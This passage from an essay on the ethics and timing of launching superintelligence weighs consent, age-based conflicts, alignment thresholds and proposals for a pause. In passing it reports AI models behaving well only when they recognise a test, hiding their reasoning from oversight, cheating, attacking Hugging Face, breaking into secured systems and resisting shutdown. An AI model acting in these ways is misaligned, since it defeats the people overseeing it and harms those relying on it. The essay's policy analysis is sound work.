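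In the online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the analysis ignores the patient's wishes and lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. Bostrom disagrees. He says the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone else can still work out the trade-offs to help him choose. Similarly, one can study how a launch date would affect people's interests without settling who should pick it. He also expects that whoever decides will probably not do so in the most legitimate way, so he thinks the main question is how people with some influence should use that influence.

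This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But a good surgeon asks what the patient wants before recommending anything, and people want things that a count of life-years leaves out. One of the reader's examples is the wish to live in a world one understands. Bostrom answers that AI could explain the world better, and that most people already don't understand most technology. He may be right, but people who dislike that prospect could still reasonably refuse the operation.

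### Asking permission

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing all four of them, so any sane passenger would say no.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. He grants that a new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but objects that it could also kill far more people, that nobody can estimate the risk reliably, and that Altman, unlike the driver, doesn't ask the people he puts at risk. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 without a catastrophe, but the complaint still applies, because the driver should ask first even if the taxi clears the gap.

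The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent. Before it, three physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and nobody outside the project had any say.

The taxi story leaves out the reason people want to hurry. Suppose one of the relatives is having a heart attack and will die unless she reaches hospital within five minutes. She now has a good reason to say yes, but the others still have reasons to say no.

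Medicine deals with such cases by letting each patient decide for himself, but a launch would affect everyone at once. Häggström accepts that medical informed consent doesn't apply here. If everyone had a veto, nobody could carry out a project that affected many people, and technical progress would stop. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything short of a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals can't opt out.

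Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democracy. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he thinks neither condition is met. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he calls unanimity "a bit much" but considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum. Häggström finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

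Permission for one launch would also not cover the next. Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction in order to continue developing AI, and calls the highest such risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying this limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Voters would therefore have to approve a limit on the total risk.

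#### Delay without consent

People who die during a pause haven't agreed to it either. A 75-year-old with cancer might gladly accept the risk, and a government that bans superintelligence takes that choice away from him. If decisions that affect everyone needed everyone's consent, launching superintelligence and banning it would both be wrong.

This is a good reason to reject a universal veto, but it doesn't make the two choices morally equivalent. Many people would let a dying man try an experimental drug, because he risks only his own life, but they wouldn't let him put it in the water supply, even if he were certain to die otherwise. Those who die during a pause die of diseases they already had or would have developed anyway, whereas a failed launch would kill healthy people who might have lived for decades. Most people probably give this difference some weight, though someone who thinks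 that letting a person die is as bad as killing him will give it little.

### Conflicts between old and young

Suppose a government can launch superintelligence today at a 50 per cent risk of extinction, or in 70 years at a 1 per cent risk. A 55-year-old who thinks only of himself should want the launch today. Using Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years for life expectancy after a successful launch, he would gain 700 years on average. If the government waits, he might live another 15 to 50 years, but he will almost certainly die before the launch, when he would be 125.

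If he also cares about all the generations who might come later, he should want to wait, because waiting cuts the chance of losing them from one in two to one in a hundred. If he cares equally about everyone now alive but not about later generations, he should still want to launch today. Even if a quarter of the people now alive were still living in 70 years, waiting would give people now alive fewer than 400 years each on average, compared with 700 from a launch today.

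His newborn granddaughter's interests differ from his. At present death rates, about three in four American babies live to 70, so waiting would give her about 1,100 years on average. She should prefer to wait even if she cares only about herself.

The example is artificially stark because it has no date in between. The next table starts from the same 50 per cent risk and assumes that research cuts it by 10 per cent a year. It applies Bostrom's timing formula to each person's own risk of death, assuming that this risk doubles with every eight years of age and that a quarter of 70-year-olds die within ten years.

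| Age now | Best wait for that person | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 years | 2% |
| 40 | 20 years | 6% |
| 55 | 13 years | 12% |
| 70 | 7 years | 24% |
| 85 | Under 2 years | 42% |

Health matters as much as age. By the same formula, a patient of any age who expects to live only one more year should want an immediate launch at any risk up to about 90 per cent.

No launch date suits all of these people. If the launch comes after 13 years, as the 55-year-old would like, about four in five of today's 85-year-olds will already have died. The 20-year-old will face a risk of nearly 13 per cent, which he could have cut to 2 per cent by waiting longer. The losers will be dead, so the winners cannot compensate them as they might after an ordinary political decision.

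Bostrom argues that poor, downtrodden or miserable people should want an earlier launch than comfortable people, because they have less to lose and more to gain. He adds that what people say they want may not match these narrow interests, for example because groups may disagree about how risky AGI is.

### Priority for the worse off

Many philosophers and policy analysts think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. On this view, called prioritarianism, giving a year of healthy life to a sick and unhappy person does more good than giving it to a healthy and happy one. Bostrom concludes that prioritarians should want superintelligence sooner than his other models suggest, because the worse off have less to lose from a launch, and those who are old or sick don't have time to wait for a safer one.

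Bostrom argues that people in poor countries can expect to die sooner than people in rich ones, so their younger populations don't give them a reason to delay superintelligence. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and having a younger population narrows the gap in remaining years of life but doesn't close it.

His argument depends on the treatments reaching the poor. A failed launch would kill rich and poor alike, but after a successful one the poor might wait a long time for medicines that the rich already had. If so, they would bear the full risk for a smaller or later benefit.

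It is also unclear whether the old are worse off than the young. Bostrom considers several ways of judging this:

| What makes someone badly off | Who gets more weight | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | The old | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| Having a short life in total | Those who would die youngest; in rich countries, on average, older people | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
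| Dying before about 70 | The young | Later |

Bostrom explains the result for total lifespan by arguing that, if life expectancy keeps rising, today's children in rich countries will live longer than their grandparents. He estimates that people now around 80 have the shortest expected lifespans, because anyone much older has already outlived the average.

Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived count against a person. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, but only one dose exists. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years. He thinks their claims are equal, or that the 20-year-old's may be stronger because he has fewer years left.

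The case is convincing, but it proves little about old and young people in general, because both patients would otherwise die at the same age. Suppose instead that the dose would give twenty more years either to a 20-year-old who will otherwise die at 30 or to a 75-year-old who will otherwise die at 85. Each has ten years left without the dose, but many people would still choose the 20-year-old, because the 75-year-old has already had a long life.

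#### Whether seventy years is enough

The last row of the table is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that a life is complete after about seventy years and more years add little. If so, superintelligence has much less to offer, although it might still make life better. Old people would lose little from a failed launch and gain little from a longer life, while young people could lose most of a normal life, so the best launch date would be considerably later.

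On a related view in medical ethics, which Bostrom traces to John Harris and Alan Williams, everyone is entitled to "fair innings". Someone who dies at 30 has been cheated of years that most people get, so health services should help a patient of that age before one who has already reached a normal age. This claim about fairness doesn't imply that life after 70 has little value. Bostrom points out that if people normally lived to 500, the fair share would presumably rise too.

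He rejects the full cup view because he thinks people confuse age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and pain. If medicine restored a 75-year-old's health and her friends would also live a long time, it is hard to see why her next year should be worth less than a 40-year-old's. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, and people making decisions on their behalf underestimated how much they valued the time.

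This reply is strong against the full cup view but weaker against fair innings. The 75-year-old may have excellent reasons to want another century, but it can still be unfair to risk a child's first seventy years to get it for her. Judged by total lifespan, a five-year-old killed in a failed launch would be among the worst-off people who had ever lived. Someone who gives priority to those who end up worst off, not just those who are badly off now, could therefore favour delay. Bostrom discusses this danger to the young as a consequence of the full cup view, but it matters to anyone who thinks dying early is worse than dying late.

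### Two gambles with the same expected deaths

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected share of people who die in a launch. A reader used this to test his now-or-never comparison, on which a launch raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent. Consider two offers:

- The shared gamble: there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, and otherwise everyone lives another 1,400 years on average.
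- The sacrifice: 97 per cent of people certainly die, and the other 3 per cent live another 1,400 years on average.

Both options cause about 8 billion expected deaths. If the survivors of the sacrifice are chosen at random, both also give each person an average of 42 remaining years of life, slightly more than the 40 they have now. By this comparison, the two are equally good and marginally better than doing nothing.

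The reader expects nearly everyone to find the sacrifice horrible. He argues that anyone who cares at all about people not yet born should find the shared gamble even worse, because the sacrifice leaves about 250 million people who could have children and rebuild, while the shared gamble will probably leave nobody. He concludes that only someone who is purely selfish, or willing to accept the sacrifice, should accept the shared gamble.

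Bostrom replied that his comparison covers only life expectancy and ignores how gains and losses are distributed. He also gave two reasons for treating the offers differently. Killing people chosen at random may be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. The sacrifice also gives everyone an equal chance but leads to extremely unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to.

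The point about equality is a good one. In the shared gamble nobody lives for centuries because others died, so a person could prefer it without being selfish. The point about killing does less to support hurrying, because a developer who launches a system that he believes has a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is doing much more than allowing technology to advance. The sacrifice is so repellent partly because its victims never agreed to it, which would also be true of the shared gamble.

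The reader also applied the test to Bostrom's timing model, where the risks are less extreme. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch in the model is when it reaches 32 per cent. Launching then gives people a life expectancy of 774 years from the start of the wait. The matching sacrifice would kill about 2.6 billion of today's 8.2 billion people so that the rest could live for centuries. Few people would vote for that, though more might accept a 32 per cent risk shared with everyone else.

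### What a majority might accept

Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these gambles. In his reply to Bostrom, he imagines asking the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000. He expects most people to dismiss the question as absurd rather than name even 1 per cent. He offers no survey to support this, and when a reader challenged him, he admitted that his evidence was anecdotal. The reader would happily accept 1 per cent and seriously consider 20.

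A supporter of a fast launch could reply that people are confused, and that on reflection they would want what Bostrom's calculations recommend. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects taking a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone for a chance to give them very long lives.

The wording of a referendum could easily decide the result. The same majority might refuse both to let a company take a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and to let a government hold back a cure for ageing for ten years. To find out what people would consent to, a referendum would have to include the risk and the deaths from waiting in the same question.

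Even perfectly informed voters might choose a later launch date than the optimal one in Bostrom's models. If everyone alive today voted only for the date best for their own lifespan, on the assumptions behind the table of ages, the winning date would be the one preferred by a person of median age, a little over 30, who would want to wait about 24 years. The wait in Bostrom's simple model is nine years. If a launch required two-thirds of people to agree, 20-year-olds would have to agree too, and the wait would be about 30 years. Under either rule, at least three-quarters of today's 70-year-olds would die before the launch.

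## Delaying superintelligence until alignment is solved

Voters who wanted to wait 24 or 30 years would need some way to stop anyone from launching sooner, and the wait would help them only if researchers used it to make the launch safer. The case for delay therefore has four premises:

1. Launching superintelligence with present knowledge would be very dangerous.
2. More time would make it less dangerous.
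3. Somebody can enforce the delay.
4. The deaths and other losses in the meantime are bearable.

Enforcement matters because a delay that only some developers follow can be worse than no delay. If the most careful developers stop and the others don't, a careless one will launch superintelligence first.

### What would count as solved

People can't tell how long to wait "until alignment is solved" unless they know what would count as a solution. They could require a proof, a tested argument for safety, or a risk below some stated level.

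Programmers can prove mathematically that certain small programs will never do certain things. But a proof covers only what people can define precisely. For a superintelligence, somebody would have to define mathematically what people intend or would accept, and then prove that an enormous neural network, which nobody wrote by hand, will pursue it in every situation. If the definition left something out, the system could still be misaligned even if the proof were flawless. Nobody is close to proving this for any large AI model, so requiring a proof would amount to a ban with no foreseeable end.

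Engineers who run railways or nuclear plants write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They don't have to prove that accidents are impossible, but a regulator checks the argument for flaws. Developers could do the same for AI, but it is hard to say how much evidence would be enough. To be 95 per cent confident that a machine fails less than once in a thousand uses, a tester needs about 3,000 uses in a row without a failure. Developers could easily run that many trials of an AI model, but the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could pass three million trials and still be unsafe. A convincing safety case for a superintelligence would therefore also need evidence of the system's goals, perhaps from studying its internal workings.

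McAleese suggests that one could call alignment solved when the risk from launching falls to a low probability, such as 1 in 1,000. A threshold like this lets people compare the remaining risk with the deaths from waiting. It is far stricter than the 6 to 19 per cent risk at which one should launch under Bostrom's simple model. The table shows how long people would have to wait if the risk started at 50 per cent, allowing for an ageing population.

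| How fast research lowers the risk | Years until it reaches 1 in 1,000 | Share of people now alive who die first |
|---|---|---|
| By half each year | 9 | 8% |
| By a fifth each year | 28 | 31% |
| By one percentage point each year (McAleese's guess) | 50 | 66% |
| By a tenth each year | 59 | 79% |

In the bottom row, the risk takes 20 years to fall from 50 to 6 per cent and another 39 to fall to 0.1 per cent. Those last 39 years would be far too long a wait for someone who counts only people now alive, but someone who also counts future generations might accept most of them, though the optimal launch in Binder's model comes when the risk is just under 1 per cent.

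Nobody can measure the risk directly, so developers would need something like a safety case to show that they had met a risk threshold. The two standards therefore work best together. It would also help to set the threshold before anyone has a finished system, because a company that owns a superintelligence worth trillions of dollars will easily find reasons to think the risk is low enough.

### Whether time buys safety

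McAleese says alignment research could slow down as researchers use up the easy ideas, or speed up as more people join the field. Their work should also become more relevant over time, because the AI they study will look more like the AI that eventually matters. He guessed in 2022 that these effects would roughly cancel out, so that the risk would fall linearly over time.

On that guess, the risk of an immediate launch should have fallen from 50 to about 46 per cent by now. There is no way to check this, but time alone does not seem to have reassured researchers. In AI Impacts' surveys, their median estimate of the risk doubled between 2023 and late 2024. This is weak evidence against progress, since some respondents may simply have decided that dangerous AI would arrive sooner.

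One likely reason is that AI systems have become more capable in the meantime. In a September 2026 essay that Noahpinion quotes, Amodei wrote that developers must slow their progress on capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Suppose a year of safety research removes a tenth of the risk, but more capable systems built that year add a tenth. The risk then falls by only 1 per cent a year (0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99). If developers stopped making systems more capable and continued the safety research, it would fall by 10 per cent. A pause could therefore reduce the risk much more than the same number of years spent racing.

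Safety researchers have had some successes with current models, such as the instruction that stopped Claude's cheating from turning into wider bad behaviour. But some of their methods may be becoming less effective. Investigators worked out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, a method that works only if a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes concern that newer systems do more on their own and reveal less of their internal reasoning. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of the leading developers, told AP that "it's harder to conduct oversight" of more powerful models. If she is right, researchers will need to replace some of what they learned in the past few years.

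#### Leaving the research to AI

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI lab employees reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". If AI systems can improve AI, they might also be able to work on alignment, and a one-year pause could then produce decades' worth of safety research. Most experiments on AI models, unlike trials of anti-aging drugs, don't require waiting for people to age.

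But people would have to check the results of automated research, which is easier for capabilities than for alignment. Researchers can see whether a new model scores higher on capabilities, but they have no such score for whether a superintelligence is aligned, and a misaligned assistant might give them work that only looks right. Automation will therefore probably speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, at least until people find better ways of checking. That is a reason to hold back capabilities research while expanding alignment research.

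Safety work and capabilities work are hard to separate in practice. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product. A law that ignored the difference between the two aims could easily stop safety work as well. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that under one bill before the US Congress, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune the largest systems during a pause. Yet alignment researchers often learn by retraining a model and seeing how its behaviour changes, as Anthropic did in its cheating experiment. Unless regulators exempted such work, a pause meant to give safety researchers time would prevent them from running these experiments on the largest systems.

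### Stopping now or stopping late

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the system they are worried about, because until then researchers don't know which algorithms it will use. McAleese similarly argues that experiments on the wrong kind of AI may be of little use.

Bostrom also worries that if a pause comes too early and seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse a later one that would do more good. He also worries that if campaigners demand a pause, don't get one, and no disaster follows, people may ignore their next warning.

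The case for stopping now is that a finished system is dangerous to keep, because it might escape, somebody might steal it, or its owners might lose patience and deploy it. Under the rates Bostrom assumes, ten years of research before the system exists would cut a 50 per cent risk to about 30 per cent, while ten years with the finished system would cut it to about 19 per cent. Stopping now would still be safer if the finished system had more than a 14 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe during those ten years.

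Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weak systems will carry over to a superintelligence, so they are unwilling to build one before alignment is solved. The same doubt is also a reason not to stop early, because researchers would spend the pause studying only weak systems. Yudkowsky and Soares propose having smarter people do the research.

A compromise would be to stop at the most capable system that people can still reliably shut down. Researchers could then work with something close to superintelligence without risking everyone's life. METR judged early in 2026 that AI agents inside the leading companies could not withstand a determined effort to shut them down, so the systems of that time would have met this condition. If capabilities keep rising quickly, however, the best time to stop may not be much later than now.

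### What people have proposed

Yudkowsky and Soares want the earliest and longest stop. Bostrom notes that their treaty would have no time limit, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually. He also notes that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the transition. Even if scientists could begin tomorrow, the children would need about twenty years to grow up and more time to do the research. If the plan took thirty years, about a third of the people now alive would die before it finished. The plan might also fail, since nobody knows how much intelligence the problem requires.

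The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a shorter statement in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. AI Safety Newsletter reports more than 50,000 signatories. Requiring public support comes close to the collective consent that Häggström wants. Requiring scientific consensus is also demanding, because a sizeable minority of scientists could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

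In *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies ask the US government to help create the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). More than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter would not by itself stop AI development, but it is useful because a government that decided to stop it tomorrow would have few ways to check whether anyone had complied.

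In September, Amodei argued that the slowdown had become necessary. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Noahpinion thinks the support of other AI leaders shows that their fear is sincere, because slowing down would let smaller competitors catch up. That holds if the slowdown binds only the leading companies, but one that binds everybody could protect them instead. Joel Thayer, writing in Townhall, calls the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "dubious". Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, said that Amodei had not gone "nearly far enough" and called for a ban on AI that improves itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

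#### A leader that spends its lead

The leading developer could also pause voluntarily and use its lead over rivals for safety work. OpenAI delayed some training runs after the attack on Hugging Face, so companies sometimes slow down without a law requiring it. A lead of a few months would allow only an equally short pause, but that time could be valuable if safety research on a finished system initially progresses as fast as Bostrom assumes.

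The leader can use its advantage to delay only once, and its rivals' systems will be no safer unless it shares what it learns. A company that plans to do this must first gain that advantage, so the plan can become an excuse for racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no company thinks it can stop alone, which is why so many AI company employees have turned to governments.

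#### Bills in the US Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. That much training would take about twelve days on 10,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second.

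Neither the pause nor the ban in the bill depends on researchers solving alignment. The pause would end when the department was ready, even if the science had not advanced. A president who left the department short of staff could, perhaps without meaning to, prolong the pause for years. The ban would stay in force even if somebody solved alignment, unless Congress repealed it. Anyone who hopes that superintelligence will eventually cure ageing therefore has reason to prefer the pause to the ban.

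Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also defines superintelligence very broadly. Its definition includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, which is closer to AGI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria in the bill, such as the ability to speed up AI research or to get into secured systems without permission, which OpenAI's agents did in July. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. A narrower definition would meet this objection but would be easier to evade.

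Some employees of AI companies support the bill anyway. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Other lawmakers prefer narrower triggers. Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit AI capable of improving itself until federal safeguards are in place. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that he told NBC nobody can build such a system yet. Banning something before it exists avoids Reason's objection, but AI already writes much of the code for its successors, so lawmakers would have to decide how much human involvement is enough. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would let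 the commerce secretary halt a developer's work if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", but this would work only if the secretary recognised the danger in time.

The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | What triggers the stop | Who enforces it | How long it lasts and what ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Starts as soon as governments agree | Governments, through controls on AI, computing infrastructure and research | No time limit; people with enhanced intelligence would guide the way out |
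| October 2025 statement | Starts as soon as governments agree | Governments, by means still to be settled | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | A later decision that a slowdown is necessary | An international system that doesn't exist yet | Left open |
| Amodei's plan | Starts now, as a slowdown rather than a halt | Evaluators inside companies, then agreements among companies and countries | Until work on preventing the risks keeps up |
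| A leader spending its lead | The leader's own judgment | The leader | Until rivals catch up |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Starts when the bill becomes law | A new federal department; up to 20 years in prison | Until the department has staff and rules |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Starts when the bill becomes law | The same | Permanent |
| Khanna's planned bill | AI that can improve itself | A new federal agency and criminal penalties | Until federal safeguards exist |
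| FRONTIER Act order | An official finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary | Depends on the order |

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills. The companies had signed an accord with President Trump that includes internal and external auditors, but it is voluntary. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. That is short of the 67 and 290 votes needed to override a veto if every member votes, and Trump prefers to let the industry regulate itself. Public opinion may put pressure on him. In a September poll reported by AP, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The question didn't mention what they might lose under a ban, so the result doesn't show that they would accept a long one.

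### How a pause could fail

Some of the failures on Bostrom's list would only waste effort. For example, Congress might pass rules that create a lot of paperwork without reducing the real danger. Other failures could leave the world less safe than if nobody had tried to pause.

#### Rivals keep going

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that if America slowed down it would "lose the race to China". According to Noahpinion, this concern is entirely reasonable because the United States is only barely ahead.

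The danger of a unilateral pause depends on who might launch first instead. Suppose a careful developer could launch now at a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause and then launch at 15 per cent. If a careless rival would launch at 40 per cent, the pause reduces the overall risk only if it gives the rival less than a one-in-five chance of launching first. A unilateral pause is therefore a poor idea for a developer that is much safer than its rivals and only slightly ahead of them.

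An agreement could change this, but whether it holds depends partly on how dangerous both sides think a launch is. Suppose two countries each value winning the race safely at 100 points, having both sides wait at 60, letting the other side win safely at 20, and everyone's death at zero. If a launch has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, a country that races while the other waits can expect 90 points. That beats 60, so both will be tempted to cheat. At a 50 per cent risk, racing is worth only 50, so neither country wants to start as long as it can see the other waiting. But if either suspects the other of racing, it will race too, because it would rather win than lose.

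Two governments that both fear superintelligence may therefore need little more than reliable inspections, while two that think it fairly safe would also need penalties. Khanna believes China is in the first group. He argues that it doesn't want to lose control of its models either, and that self-improving AI is an even bigger risk to such a closed society. He may be right about China's interests, but its leaders may not see them that way. Some American AI leaders have said they would stop if others did. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office cites Hassabis, who said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused too.

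#### The work moves to the military

A government might stop companies from building superintelligence but exempt its own armed forces. Bostrom fears this would lead to more destructive uses of AI, less democratic oversight, a greater chance of a coup and perhaps worse alignment research. One reply is to allow no exemption. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill says that no "person or entity" may develop superintelligence, but it doesn't mention the military.

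The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing it. A ban on superintelligence without inspections of military laboratories could fail in the same way, leaving the countries that obeyed it unaware that others were still developing superintelligence.

#### Computing power piles up

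During a pause on AI training, chip makers could keep making better chips, and researchers could keep finding ways to do more with them. When the pause ended, developers could use all of these advances at once. Bostrom expects the sudden jump to be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because people would have had no practice living with the intermediate systems. In the worst case, ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to run a superintelligence, and no government could control them all.

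If the computing needed to train a given system halved every year, a system that now needs 10²⁵ operations would need about a thousandth as many after ten years. A single chip that would now take 317 years to train it could then do so in about four months, and a limit based on today's training runs would be useless. Sanders and Casar's bill partly allows for this by having the new department adjust the threshold every year.

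Yudkowsky and Soares would also restrict chips and research on algorithms. Sanders has proposed a moratorium on new data centres, which would slow the build-up of hardware until Congress had passed safeguards. The objection is therefore much stronger against a pause that covers only training than against a broad one. However, a broad pause requires governments to control many more things.

#### Enforcement becomes oppressive

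To enforce a pause, governments might create a powerful system of control and later use it for other purposes. They would not need such a system at first, because training the largest AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips in enormous buildings. Inspectors could watch a few dozen companies and leave everyone else alone.

The longer a pause lasts, the more people its enforcers have to watch. Once a single chip is enough to build superintelligence, inspectors would have to look inside homes and offices. A ban on research into algorithms is more intrusive still, because it forbids ideas that someone could work out on paper. A five-year pause might need nothing worse than export controls and visits to data centres, while one that lasted two generations could put freedom at serious risk. The risk to freedom is therefore a good argument for using a pause quickly, but a weaker one against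 pausing at all.

#### The pause never ends

Bostrom also fears that governments would keep extending a temporary pause until it became effectively permanent, and that people would never get the benefits of superintelligence. Regulators may worry more about approving a disaster than about delaying a cure, because voters blame them for disasters but hardly notice delays.

Counting only people now alive, one can estimate how high the chance of a pause becoming permanent would have to be to outweigh its benefits. Suppose safety research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, the pause is meant to end when that risk reaches 6 per cent, and life expectancy is 1,400 years after a successful launch and 40 years without one. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the pause takes about eleven years and is better than an immediate launch only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 6 per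 cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the pause takes about twenty years and is worthwhile as long as that chance is below roughly 36 per cent. The possibility of a pause never ending should therefore worry people who think the danger from AI is moderate much more than those who think it is severe.

Lawmakers could reduce the danger with a pause that expires on a fixed date unless they vote to renew it. Anyone who wanted more time would then have to show what progress had been made in the last few years. But the pause might expire by accident, or because an impatient company had lobbied against renewal, while the systems were still lethal.

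#### Other dangers remain

A pause would leave people exposed for longer to wars, engineered pandemics and other dangers, though by Ord's estimates even slow progress on alignment would at first reduce risk by more than these dangers add. That could change if the pause itself made the world more dangerous. Bostrom suggests that a pause could cause a recession and make people gloomier about the future, leading them to fight harder over what they already have.

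Existing AI systems would also remain in use. Criminals could still misuse them to break into computers or get help with weapons, and a pause that covers only new training would not prevent this. Governments could use the time, and the AI they already had, to protect hospitals, power grids and biology laboratories. That work would be worth doing even if no one ever launches a superintelligence.
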